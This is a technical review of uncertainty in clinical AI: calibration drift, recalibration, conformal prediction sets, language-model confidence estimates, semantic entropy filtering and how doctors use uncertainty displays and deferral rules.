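A doctor may have good reason to disagree with even a well-calibrated system. The strictest standard of calibration requires the risk to be right for every combination of patient features, which Van Calster and colleagues call utopian in the 2019 article. Hospitals can realistically check only whether the risk is right on average among patients with the same score. Those 300 patients at 30% include some who wheeze and some who don't. The system can't distinguish between them but the woman's doctor can, so he may be right to put her risk below the group's average even if that average is correct.

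### When the hospital or the patients change

Calibration can deteriorate even if nobody alters the system. The 2019 article lists several causes. Disease rates differ between hospitals, the mix of patients changes with referral and treatment policies, and hospitals may measure the same thing differently. An overfitted model, which has learned chance patterns in its development data, gives new patients probabilities that are too extreme.

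When a model is used at a new site, its ranking of patients often holds up better than its probabilities. *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* describes a model for thyroid cancers that resist radioactive iodine. At a second site its AUROC was still close to 0.90, but only 61 cases occurred for every 100 it predicted. The model in *A clinical-deep learning model for prolonged length of stay*, which covers patients recovering from aortic repair, instead underestimated risk at a second hospital. It was almost perfectly calibrated at the first hospital, but at the second the odds of a long stay were about five times what it predicted, so a predicted 20% corresponded to roughly 56%. The paper suggests that the hospitals may have had different discharge policies, which data about the patients' arteries would not reveal.

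Hospitals can correct a model's probabilities without rebuilding the model. The simplest method multiplies every patient's odds (the probability of having the condition divided by the probability of not having it) by the same factor. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* used this correction for a model of coronary aneurysms in Kawasaki disease, an inflammation of the blood vessels that mainly affects children. The aneurysms occurred in 2.4% of patients in the Suzhou cohort and 9.7% in the Fuzhou cohort.

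A single factor can't correct probabilities that are too extreme as well as too high. Van Calster and colleagues describe a coronary disease model developed on patients of whom 31% had the disease, then tested in Innsbruck, where 44% did. The model overestimated the risk in Innsbruck, although the higher disease rate there would suggest an underestimate. Its probabilities were also too extreme, so researchers had to re-estimate the weight of each predictor. A hospital therefore can't work out the right correction from its local disease rate alone.

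Isotonic regression is more flexible. It pools patients with neighbouring scores and gives each pool its observed rate, while ensuring that a higher score never gives a lower risk. In the example above, it would turn 10%, 30% and 60% into 8%, 20% and 40%. *Episode- and Hospital-Level Modeling of Pan-Resistant Healthcare-Associated Infections (2020–2024)* applied it to a model trained on only 210 cases.

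| | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-validation during development | 0.058 | 0.088 |
| Patients from 2024 | 0.353 | 0.326 |
| Patients from 2024, after isotonic recalibration | about 0 | 0.207 |

Recalibration removed the measured calibration error, but the Brier score remained more than twice as high as in development. The correction could change the probability assigned to each score, but it couldn't restore the model's lost ability to distinguish higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones. If the researchers fitted the correction to the same patients they tested it on, an expected calibration error (ECE) near zero was guaranteed and is weak evidence of how well calibrated the model was in 2025.

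Checking calibration requires data from many patients. The 2019 article cites a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the condition and 200 without it for a precise calibration curve. At an embolism rate of 14.8%, that means about 1,350 patients. A department that assesses five such patients a day would need nine months to reach that number, and its patient population might change in the meantime. Until a hospital has checked calibration, it can still use a model to rank patients for review, but it can't treat a predicted 0.3 as a 30% risk. *Validation, Calibration and Transparency, More than Accuracy* gives this warning about models of antibiotic resistance.

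### From probabilities to a list of diagnoses

Conformal prediction turns a model's probabilities into a prediction set, a list of possible diagnoses. Over many patients, the list includes the true diagnosis at a chosen rate, even if the model's probabilities are not calibrated. The common version, split conformal prediction, requires cases with known diagnoses that the developers did not use to train the model.

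1. For each of these n calibration cases, calculate a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis. A high score means that the model thought the true diagnosis unlikely.
2. Choose an acceptable error rate, α. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one ranked (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
3. For a new patient, list every diagnosis whose probability is at least 1 minus that score.

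Suppose the hospital has 99 calibration cases and wants the list to contain the true diagnosis 90% of the time, so α is 0.1. The rank is 100 × 0.9 = 90. If the 90th smallest score is 0.80, the system lists every diagnosis with a probability of 0.20 or more. A model that compares several diagnoses gives the breathless woman a probability of 0.45 for embolism, 0.30 for pneumonia, 0.15 for pericarditis (inflammation of the sac around the heart) and 0.10 for everything else, including asthma. Her prediction set contains embolism and pneumonia.

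If the new patient comes from the same population as the 99 others, her score is equally likely to take any place when all 100 scores are ranked. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the true diagnosis is on her list. This proof requires exchangeability, which means that the order of the patients carries no information. It holds even if the model is poor, although the lists are then longer.

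The 90% describes how the procedure performs over many patients, not the chance that this woman has either embolism or pneumonia. For her, the model's probabilities for the two diseases add up to only 75%. Other patients make up the difference, such as a man with a broken leg and swollen calf whose list contains only embolism, at 0.98. Bellotti and Zhao misread the percentage in their introductory example, in which a set of two diseases at the 95% level supposedly contains the patient's disease "with 95% probability". *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) finds the same error in applied papers that call prediction sets personalised or individualised measures of uncertainty.

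The 90% is also an average over the calibration cases that the hospital might have drawn. With 99 cases, a particular hospital's rate will usually fall between 83% and 95%. With 1,000 cases, the range narrows to about 88% to 92%.

This scoring rule can produce an empty list in the hardest cases, for example when the model spreads its probability over eight diagnoses and none reaches 0.20. A doctor might find an empty list reassuring, although it means that the model's output is highly uncertain. Other scoring rules add up the probabilities from the most likely diagnosis downwards, so difficult cases tend to get longer lists.

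A list of possible diagnoses may also fail to help the doctor decide what to do. If he has to choose between a scan and a blood test, "embolism or pneumonia" doesn't tell him which to order. Hullman and colleagues note that a prediction set doesn't show how credible each entry is, so a system should probably show the probabilities too. The problem is worst when there are only two possible answers. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) shows that a system could reach 90% coverage by giving a correct single answer for 80% of patients, a wrong one for 10%, and both answers for the other 10%. It could also reach 90% by answering "benign or malignant" for 90% of patients and giving a wrong answer for the other 10%.

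### Patients whom the average leaves out

Average coverage of 90% can include a group with much lower coverage. Suppose the prediction set contains the true diagnosis for 70% of patients with chronic lung disease, who make up a tenth of the total, and for 92.2% of everyone else. Of 1,000 patients, the set omits the true diagnosis for 30 of the 100 with lung disease and about 70 of the other 900. Overall coverage is the promised 90%, but patients with lung disease are almost four times as likely to have their diagnosis left out.

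Prediction sets may omit the correct diagnosis too often for patients with the most dangerous condition. Mehrtens and colleagues trained five networks to distinguish seven skin conditions and built prediction sets using 500 calibration images. Coverage met the target overall, but it was above the target for ordinary moles, the most common class, and below it for melanoma and every other class.

The usual remedy is to calibrate each group separately. Suppose the hospital does this for patients with chronic lung disease and the score at the required rank is 0.90 instead of 0.80. Every diagnosis with a probability of 0.10 or more now goes on the list, so pericarditis joins embolism and pneumonia. Asthma stays off the list if the model gives it a probability below 0.10. The list will include the true diagnosis for 90% of patients with lung disease, but the doctor will have more diagnoses to rule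 out.

How much longer the lists become depends on the method. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) finds that several methods designed to protect sensitive groups improve their coverage but often produce much longer lists. Its experiments include hospital records from the MIMIC-IV database. Numerical predictions get wider intervals instead of longer lists. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Prediction of Randomly-Timed Biomarker Trajectories with Conformal Bands* (2025) predicts how brain volumes change. When its intervals had the same width for everyone, they contained the true value less often than intended in groups defined by diagnosis and by a gene linked to Alzheimer's disease. Calibrating each group separately widened these groups' intervals enough to reach the target. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026), also on Alzheimer's disease, reports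 a method that matched the coverage of an established alternative with intervals up to about 35% narrower in clinical subgroups, so some of the extra width is avoidable.

Separate calibration also needs more data. At 90% coverage, a group needs at least nine calibration cases, since (9 + 1) × 0.9 = 9. With eight, the threshold would be the ninth smallest of eight scores, which doesn't exist, so the system has to list every diagnosis. A hospital that wanted 99 cases for every combination of two sexes, four age bands and three ethnic groups would need 2,376, and collecting enough cases for the rarest combinations might take years. Mehrtens and colleagues add that a hospital with that much data might do better using it to improve the model.

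Group-wise calibration protects only the groups that someone defined, and it fails like any other calibration when the patients change. Mehrtens and colleagues trained networks to find tumours in tissue images from three clinics. Coverage fell below the target on images from two other clinics, and when the researchers changed only the proportion of images that contained a tumour. Recalibrating on 1,000 images from the new clinics restored coverage.

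### Where the doubt comes from

A probability or a prediction set shows how much doubt there is but not what to do about it. In *Position Paper*, Fan (2025) distinguishes uncertainty caused by noise in the data, by gaps in what the model has learned, and by patients unlike those in its training data. Fan argues that a system should explain where its uncertainty comes from, so that clinicians can decide when to rely on it and when to seek another opinion. Structured uncertainty is a report that gives this explanation, and it could cover four sources of doubt.

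| Source of doubt | How a system can detect it | How the detection fails | What the doctor can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy or missing input | Recalculate with other plausible values and see how far the output moves | An entry that is precise but false raises no alarm | Measure again or ask the patient |
| A patient unlike the training data | Measure how far the record lies from the training records, or compare several models | The unusual feature may not be in the record, and similar models can share a mistake | Give the output less weight and ask a specialist |
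| Evidence that fits several diagnoses | See how widely the model spreads its probability | An overconfident model puts nearly all of it on one diagnosis | Order the test that best separates the candidates |
| Conflict between the model and clinical rules | Run the rules on the same patient and compare | The rule may be outdated or not apply, and both may use the same faulty record | Check whether the rule applies, then decide which to follow |

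The first method could show whether the uncertainty in the woman's heart rate matters. Her heart rate was 112 after salbutamol, but without the drug it might have been as low as 90. Suppose the system recalculates with values from 90 to 112 and the estimated risk of embolism ranges from 22% to 30%. The whole range is above 15%, so the doctor needn't spend time on the heart rate. If the range were 12% to 30%, measuring her heart rate again after the drug had worn off could change the decision.

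One technique for detecting unfamiliar patients trains a network to compress each record and rebuild it. The network learns to do this well for the kinds of patient it has seen, so a large rebuilding error suggests that the patient is unusual. Another technique trains several models and treats their disagreement, the predictive multiplicity described earlier, as a sign of uncertainty. Fan notes that such ensembles take a lot of computation to train and are slower to run, since every model has to process every patient. Both methods can also flag harmless differences, such as a new brand of scanner.

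The sources of uncertainty overlap in practice. If nobody has recorded the patient's blood oxygen, the model may spread its probability over several diagnoses because it lacks the measurement that distinguishes them. If the system reported only this spread, the doctor would order a new test when measuring blood oxygen with a finger clip would be enough.

None of the four methods would catch the error in the woman's record. The entry for the knee operation is neither missing nor vague, a 58-year-old with a recent knee replacement is an ordinary patient, and clinical rules would use the same faulty record. Structured uncertainty therefore covers only doubts that show up in the data or the model. To find this error, the doctor still has to see what the recommendation is based on.

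Fan's article argues for such reports but does not test them. A system that reports four kinds of uncertainty can also misidentify which one applies. A doctor could then repeat a measurement when the real problem is that the model's training data included no similar patients.

### What a language model's confidence is worth

The methods described so far assume a model that gives a probability for each diagnosis. A language model produces text, so developers have to measure its confidence another way. They can prompt the model to state its confidence, read the probabilities it assigned to the words in its answer, or enter the same question several times and check whether the answers agree.

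The easiest way to estimate a model's uncertainty is to ask the model how certain it is. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) gave six models 100 multiple-choice questions in each of 20 medical specialties. After each answer, the model rated its certainty from 0 to 100.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
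| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

Gemini 2.5 was the second most accurate model but one of the worst calibrated, because it was overconfident. Averaged over the six models, the ECE ranged from 0.041 for questions about skin to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. Some of this error is probably due to chance. A perfectly calibrated model that was always 90% sure would still show an average gap of about 2.4 points between its confidence and its accuracy on 100 questions, and more if its confidence varied.

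A model that always stated 80% confidence and was right 90% of the time would have an ECE of 0.10 because it was underconfident. Boie and colleagues are therefore mistaken in writing that an ECE of 0.10 means confidently wrong recommendations in at least one decision in ten. A low ECE also doesn't show that a model can identify its own mistakes, since GPT-5 could have brought its ECE close to zero by stating 91% confidence, roughly its accuracy, for every answer.

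Doctors need confidence scores that help them pick out a model's mistakes. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec et al., 2025) measured directly how well two kinds of score do this. In 2024, nine models answered 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam. The study compared the confidence each model stated with the probability it had assigned to the letter of its answer. It scored both by AUROC, the chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one.

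The models typically stated a confidence between 90 and 100, whether they were right or wrong. The AUROC of this stated confidence ranged from 0.51 for Phi-3-Mini, which is no better than chance, to 0.70 for GPT-4o. The probability of the answer letter had a higher AUROC for every model, ranging from 0.71 to 0.87. When that probability was above the best cut-off for GPT-4o, 98% of the model's answers were right, compared with 66% below it.

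The Brier scores, where lower is better, look much less impressive. GPT-4o scored 0.10 with its stated confidence and 0.09 with the letter's probability. But it answered 89% of the questions correctly, and assigning 89% confidence to every answer would have scored 0.098. On this measure, GPT-4o's stated confidence was no more informative than its overall accuracy.

Recalibration can't make stated confidence useful when a model gives nearly every answer a 95. If those answers are right 80% of the time, a hospital could display 80% instead, but nearly every answer would still show the same number. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) calls stated confidence the most practical method, because it works without access to the model's internals, but finds it poorly calibrated unless developers train the model further. Changing the prompt doesn't seem to be enough. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical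 VQA* (2026) tested models on questions about medical images and found that no prompting strategy consistently improved calibration. In *Evaluating large language models for diagnostic reasoning from unstructured clinical narratives*, a study of epilepsy, better prompts raised a confidence score calculated from the models' outputs by up to 35%, but high confidence still didn't guarantee a correct answer. *Position* (2026) cites evidence that reinforcement learning, a standard stage in training current models, can further degrade calibration.

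Not every developer reveals the probabilities of individual words, so Bentegeac and colleagues had to leave out Claude and Gemini. These probabilities are also harder to interpret when the answer is longer than one letter. Ren, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs*, give the example of a model that wrongly diagnosed anticholinergic toxicity, a form of drug poisoning. The model split the name into five pieces and gave the first, "Ant", a very low probability. The remaining pieces were almost certain once "Ant" was in place, so the average was still high, at 0.754.

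Ren and colleagues compared 27 ways of estimating confidence on open-ended diagnosis and found that none did well in every setting. As they revealed more of each case, from a single sentence to the full record, GPT-4.1's stated confidence rose almost exactly in line with its accuracy, with correlations of 0.98 or more on all three datasets. But each correlation is based on only six points, one for each amount of information, and confidence and accuracy both naturally rise as the model gets more information. The correlations show that GPT-4.1 becomes more confident as it sees more of a case, but they don't show that it is less confident about the patients it misdiagnoses. On cases adapted from licensing exams, stated confidence was poor at separating right diagnoses from wrong ones.

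### Repeated answers and semantic entropy

Asking a model the same question several times can reveal uncertainty that a single answer doesn't show, as Eryılmaz and colleagues found for medical questions. Semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary, so "pulmonary embolism" and "a clot in the lung" count as the same answer.

In *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy*, Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2026) asked the model each question 15 times, at a setting that makes its answers vary. They then used the same model to check whether each pair of answers implied each other, and grouped those that did. A group with a share P of the answers adds −P log₁₀ P to the entropy. The total is 0 when all 15 answers agree and about 1.18 when all 15 differ.

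Suppose a model gives 15 diagnoses for the breathless woman, of which nine mean embolism, four pneumonia and two asthma. The entropy is 0.40. The system would decline to answer under a limit of 0.3, the stricter of the two that Wienholt and colleagues tried. If twelve diagnoses meant embolism and three pneumonia, the entropy would be 0.22 and the system would answer.

The researchers tested this filter on 706 questions about medical images. GPT-4o answered 51.7% of all the questions correctly, and 76.3% of the 334 that passed the 0.3 limit. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 54.8% to 68.3% on the 499 questions that passed. (The paper reports 63.8%, but its figures for the two sets of questions give an overall accuracy of 68.3%.) GPT-4o's gain looks different when the easy and hard questions are counted separately.

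| GPT-4o | All questions | Right | Questions that passed the filter | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of scan, plane or organ | 375 | 74.1% | 294 | 80.6% |
| Abnormality or diagnosis | 331 | 26.3% | 40 | 45.0% |
| Total | 706 | 51.7% | 334 | 76.3% |

About two thirds of the improvement comes from the filter passing mostly questions that any radiologist could answer at a glance, such as whether the image is an MRI scan. The filter declined 88% of the questions about what was wrong with the patient, and GPT-4o got most of the rest wrong. Declining was usually the right response for this model, but a doctor who read that the filter raises accuracy to 76% would greatly overestimate the accuracy of the diagnoses it lets through.

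Agreement between answers also fails as a measure of certainty when a model makes the same mistake every time. In one of Wienholt and colleagues' examples, all 15 answers wrongly described a scan as an MRI without contrast dye. Ren and colleagues explain how this can happen with a diagnosis. Flu, a cold and pneumonia are all possible when the only symptom is fever, but a model trained on far more cases of flu may answer "flu" every time. Its consistency then reflects the training data more than the patient.

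Repetition also takes a lot of computation. Fifteen answers make 105 pairs to compare, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of answers. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) reports a statistical method that needs 41% fewer answers on average for the same performance.

### Finding the source of a language model's doubt

Repeated answers can also suggest where the uncertainty comes from. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) describes a method that asks the model several versions of the same question. If the answers to each version are consistent but differ between versions, the original question was probably unclear and the doctor should add detail. If the answers vary even when the question is clear, the model probably lacks the knowledge needed to answer it.

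MedConf, proposed by Ren and colleagues, instead measures uncertainty in the patient's information. A language model makes a diagnosis, and the software retrieves 15 passages about that disease from medical sources. The model uses the passages to list the expected symptoms and rate the importance of each. It then labels each symptom as supported, missing or contradicted, based on what the patient has reported, and gives an overall confidence from 0 to 100. In their example, a patient reports stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever, and the model suggests appendicitis. The fever supports this, but several decisive symptoms are missing, so the confidence is only 30.

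With Llama-3.1 on one dataset, MedConf's AUROC was 0.129 higher than the average of the 27 other methods. That average includes methods that did no better than chance, so the figure overstates the advantage over a sensible alternative. The labels may be more useful to a doctor than the score. For the breathless woman, the list might mark low oxygen and recent surgery as supported and a swollen calf as missing. The doctor could then examine her calf, ask her about the surgery, and strike out the surgery entry if it was wrong.

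But MedConf checks only the symptoms of the disease the model has already proposed, so it would ignore the wheeze unless the list for embolism included it. To show that the evidence supports several diagnoses, the system would have to make such a list for each one.

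## Showing uncertainty to doctors or handing cases over

A hospital can display an estimate of uncertainty beside the recommendation and leave the doctor to weigh it, or it can use the estimate to decide whether to show him the recommendation. For the breathless woman, the screen could show a 30% risk of embolism, or it could show no advice because the software has little data on patients like her. Displaying the estimate gives the doctor something to contest. Withholding doubtful advice keeps it from misleading him, though it might have corrected a mistake he was making.

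### From a probability to a decision

Hullman and colleagues explain why, in theory, an ideal decision-maker needs only a calibrated probability from a model, which they use to choose the action with the least expected harm. Let p be the probability of an embolism, B the harm of missing an embolism and C the harm of an unnecessary scan. Not scanning has an expected harm of p × B and scanning has an expected harm of (1 − p) × C, so the doctor should scan if p is greater than C/(B + C). By using a 15% threshold, the hospital implicitly treats a missed embolism as about 5.7 times as bad as an unnecessary scan.

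A doctor who knows the probability can apply his own values instead. If he thinks an unnecessary scan would do this woman twice the usual harm because of her poor kidney function, his threshold rises to 26%. Her 30% risk is still above that, but a patient with equally poor kidney function and a 20% risk should have the blood test first.

This argument assumes that the doctor has no information the model lacks. Suppose the 30% is calibrated, but 40 of every 100 patients with that estimate wheeze, and only four of those 40 have a clot. The right figure for a wheezing patient is 10%, and a doctor who relies on the 30% will order a scan that his own evidence counts against. Hullman and colleagues point out that people who expect uncertainty estimates to produce appropriate trust usually make this assumption without stating it. Hospitals keep doctors in charge partly because they expect doctors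 to know more than the record contains.

### What to do with a list of diagnoses

Even an ideal decision-maker can't work out how to act from a prediction set alone, because the set doesn't show which of its entries is more credible. Hullman and colleagues describe several ways of using a prediction set, which can lead to different treatment. Suppose the doctor's own estimates are 20% for embolism, 10% for pneumonia and 70% for asthma or something else. The system then shows him a set containing embolism and pneumonia, with 90% coverage. The hospital starts a blood thinner before the scan if the probability of embolism exceeds 55%.

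| How the doctor uses the list | His probability of embolism | Blood thinner now? |
|---|---|---|
| Rescales his own estimates so that the listed diagnoses add up to 90% | 60% | Yes |
| Treats the listed diagnoses as equally likely and ignores the rest | 50% | No |
| Prepares for the most dangerous diagnosis on the list | Not needed | Yes |
| Looks up how often earlier patients with the same list had an embolism | 40%, say | No |

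The first approach cuts the doctor's estimate for asthma and everything else from 70% to 10% only because asthma isn't on the model's list, even though the model had no information about the wheeze. The third is very cautious. Hullman and colleagues cite a proof that it is the best policy for someone who knows only the list and wants to limit the worst outcome, which may describe some medical decisions. But it could mean giving blood thinners to everyone whose list includes embolism. The last approach is the soundest, although a hospital with the necessary records could simply display the 40%.

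Lists may still help people whose attention is limited. In interviews that Hullman and colleagues cite, clinicians said they would use a prediction set to rule out conditions that make a treatment risky, or to identify patients who should stay in hospital. Both uses work only if the list includes the dangerous diagnosis when the patient has it, which average coverage does not guarantee.

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) tested such lists on three non-medical tasks, including naming objects in photographs. People were generally more accurate with a fixed number of the model's top answers than without help, and still more accurate with conformal sets. Both kinds of list contained the right answer equally often, but the conformal sets were shorter on average and their length indicated how hard each case was. Either feature could explain the advantage. The comparison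 did not include a plain probability, the format the theory favours.

### Percentages and the record on similar cases

*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) recommends showing doctors how well a system performed on past cases similar to the current one. As evidence, it reports a study of 272 people in which decisions improved when people were given this information, but not when they were told the system's overall accuracy.

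*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) describes the original experiment, a non-medical task in which US adults recruited online judged whether people in California earned more than $80,000 a year. After ten practice cases, each participant judged 40 people from facts such as age, education and working hours, and learned after every answer whether it was right. One group worked alone. The others saw an AI's advice, either by itself or with one of three additions: a statement that the AI was right 80% of the time, its confidence in that case, or its accuracy for similar people. To calculate accuracy for similar people, the researchers trained a decision tree to predict the AI's mistakes and reported how often the AI had been right about people in the same branch.

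The table shows the odds of following advice relative to the group that saw only the advice. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from that group.

| Display | Average score | Odds of following right advice | Wrong advice, low figure shown | Wrong advice, high figure shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | | | |
| Advice only | 79.0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Advice and "80% accurate" | 79.6% | 1.3* | 1.4 | 1.3 |
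| Advice and confidence | 82.5% | 2.1* | 0.6* | 2.8* |
| Advice and accuracy for similar people | 81.5% | 2.2* | 0.6* | 1.9* |

The last two displays worked as intended when the figure was informative. Participants followed correct advice more often, and resisted wrong advice when the figure was low. But they became more likely to follow wrong advice when the figure was high. Gurney and colleagues write that the record on similar cases was especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. The original results don't support this, because in those cases participants who saw the record were more likely to follow the AI than those who saw only its advice. They followed the wrong advice somewhat less often with the record than with a confidence score, but Behzad and colleagues found no significant difference between the two.

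The experiment also doesn't show that similar cases are a better guide than confidence, which produced the highest average score. The researchers chose cases in which the confidence score and the figure from similar cases fell on the same side of 80%, so they compared two ways of presenting much the same signal. They couldn't test whether a record of similar cases would expose errors that a confidence score misses. They also chose the AI's eight mistakes so that both figures were low for four and high for four. A system whose figures were high for seven of its eight mistakes would probably do more harm.

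The gains were small too. Copying the AI every time would have scored 80%, and participants with the confidence score beat that by one case in 40. The finding that showing overall accuracy didn't help while showing similar cases did comes from comparing each group with the people who worked alone. Behzad and colleagues recruited those people in a separate batch and did not randomly assign participants between that group and the others. The two displays differed by only 1.9 points, about the size of the standard error of that difference.

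A doctor might still find the system's record on similar patients easier to contest than a percentage. If the system reported that it had been right about 41 of 50 patients with breathlessness after surgery, the doctor could object that the current patient had no surgery and belongs in another group. The experiment didn't allow such challenges.

### Labels such as "high" and "low"

A system can also express its confidence in words. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 members of the public 20 logic puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw advice labelled as highly, moderately or slightly confident, and could change their answer. The researchers scripted the advice to be right half the time. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the eight puzzles where the label matched the advice (high confidence for a right answer or low for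 a wrong one), but by only two points on the seven where the label was reversed. On the other five, the advice was labelled as moderately confident.

Much of the trouble came from correct advice labelled as low confidence. Participants whose first answer was wrong usually rejected this advice, though it would have corrected them. When wrong advice was labelled as high confidence, participants who had started with the right answer still kept it more often than not. Participants also rated highly confident advice as more useful, so a hospital that chose a system by user ratings might favour one that overstated its confidence.

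Fregosi and colleagues didn't compare a calibrated system with an uncalibrated one, although they describe their result as the effect of calibration. Every participant saw both calibrated and miscalibrated cases from the same simulated AI. Even a perfectly calibrated system that is 90% confident will be wrong one time in ten, and each of those errors would count as miscalibrated in this experiment. The 20 points therefore measure how much a confidence label helps when it correctly indicates whether the AI is right. A real system's benefit would depend on how often that happens.

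Words such as "high" and "medium" are also open to interpretation. Fregosi and colleagues note that one earlier experiment treated 75% confidence as high and another treated it as medium. Numbers can be difficult too, since not everyone is comfortable with statistics. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) reports that age and familiarity with statistics affected how well people made decisions with an AI. A statement such as "of 100 patients like this, 30 have a clot" may be easier to understand than "30%".

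An uncertainty label may be changed or lost before it reaches the doctor. *Possible or Definite?* (2026) tested whether language models keep expressions of doubt when they summarise or revise clinical text. With ordinary instructions, three models preserved the original level of uncertainty less than half the time, and turned about two in five of the statements they kept into definite claims. A radiologist's "possible embolism" could become "embolism" in a summary. If a second model reads that summary, its recommendation may show high confidence because the summary left out the doubt.

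### What clinicians do with the same information

Doctors may respond differently from people guessing incomes. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* found relative AI reliance of only 10% among dermatologists and relative self-reliance of 86%. Laypeople in another study relied on AI more. The dermatologists gained 139 right answers from the advice and lost 82. Their main problem was ignoring good advice, and a display that only made them more cautious would not have solved most of that problem.

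Few researchers have tested uncertainty displays on clinicians. The scoping review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found two studies that showed users how certain the AI was. In one, this information improved diagnosis overall, but clinicians did worse when the system reported high certainty, possibly because of automation bias. In the other, explanations of low-certainty advice helped experts but not other users. The first result resembles the results for lay users, in that people trust a high certainty figure even when the AI is wrong.

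Explaining why a model is uncertain might help doctors more than an uncertainty score. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts judged a model's classifications of blood cells, first with an uncertainty score and then with an explanation of where the uncertainty came from. The explanation raised their confidence in right answers and lowered it in wrong answers that already had a high uncertainty score. For wrong answers with a low score, the effect was mixed, and some experts became more confident because the explanation matched the doubts they already had. This is the only direct evidence on structured uncertainty in this report, and it comes from five people and nine questions.

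Other studies measure how doctors feel about the display. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed outlines that software had drawn on MRI scans. Showing them the uncertainty raised their trust from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5 and cut the average review from 45 to 39 seconds. Trust rose most among the residents, from 2.8 to 3.7. Shorter reviews are an improvement if the display directs attention to the doubtful parts but a danger if physicians check less, and trust ratings can't show which happened.

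The reader's own knowledge may protect against wrong advice more than the display does. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a study in which more expert readers had about half the odds of accepting a language model's wrong suggestions. Gurney and colleagues suggest that experience with the system might also teach doctors when to doubt it. But the income experiment gave immediate feedback after every decision, while a doctor may never learn whether a patient he sent home had a clot. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports that physicians, like other people, struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions.

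### When to hand a case over

If doctors often misread uncertainty, a hospital can instead have the software act on it through a deferral rule, which passes a case to a human or withholds the advice. One radiologist in *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* complained that "the software will never say that it doesn't know".

Software that would otherwise decide alone should hand a case to a doctor if the expected harm avoided exceeds the burden of the review. That is, it should defer if L × (e_AI − e_H) > c, where e_AI and e_H are the chances that the software and the doctor would be wrong about such a case, L is the average harm of an error, and c is the burden of a review, in the same units as L. For example, if an error in sorting screening scans causes 50 units of harm and a review has a burden of 2, the software should hand over a scan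 when its chance of error is more than 4 percentage points higher than the doctor's.

| Type of case | Number | Software wrong | Doctor wrong | Harm avoided per review | Hand over? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 800 | 2% | 3% | −0.5 | No |
| Unlike the training data | 100 | 20% | 8% | 6 | Yes |
| Hard for both | 100 | 25% | 23% | 1 | No |

With these figures, software working alone makes 61 errors, for a total harm of 3,050. Handing over only the unfamiliar cases leaves 49 errors and a total of 2,650, including the burden of review. A simpler rule that hands over every case with an uncertain prediction would add the third group. It would leave 47 errors, but the total would rise to 2,750 because reviewing the added cases prevents only two more errors.

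For the hard cases, a further test may be better than relying on either the software or the doctor. A test that costs 5 units and reduces the error rate to 2% would avoid 11.5 units of harm per patient. Hullman and colleagues account for this option by treating abstaining and gathering information as an action with its own cost.

To apply the rule, a hospital has to know how often its doctors and the software each err on each type of case. In 2023, Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues built CoDoC, an early medical system based on this principle. It used past cases, which included the AI's score, the clinicians' opinion and the confirmed diagnosis, to find the range of scores in which clinicians were more reliable. On past UK breast screening data, it produced 25% fewer false alarms than the usual reading by two radiologists, missed no more cancers, and cut clinicians' workload by 66%. Records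 of past cases soon go out of date if the model, the patients or the doctors change.

A later system relies on the software's uncertainty alone. RSNA's *AI improves mammogram interpretation* (2025) describes software that estimated the probability of cancer and the uncertainty of that estimate. The software declared a mammogram normal or recalled the woman only when its estimate was certain, and otherwise two radiologists read the images. It handled 38% of the examinations alone. The combined approach found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 6.7 when radiologists read everything, and the recall rate hardly changed.

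### Withholding advice from a doctor who decides anyway

In most clinical decision support, the doctor makes the decision whether or not the software gives advice, so the relevant comparison is between the same doctor with and without advice. Let a be the number of cases in which the doctor is wrong at first and the AI is right, and b the number in which the doctor is right at first and the AI is wrong. Advice corrects errors in a × (relative AI reliance) cases and introduces errors in b × (1 − relative self-reliance) cases. It helps on balance only if it corrects more errors than it introduces.

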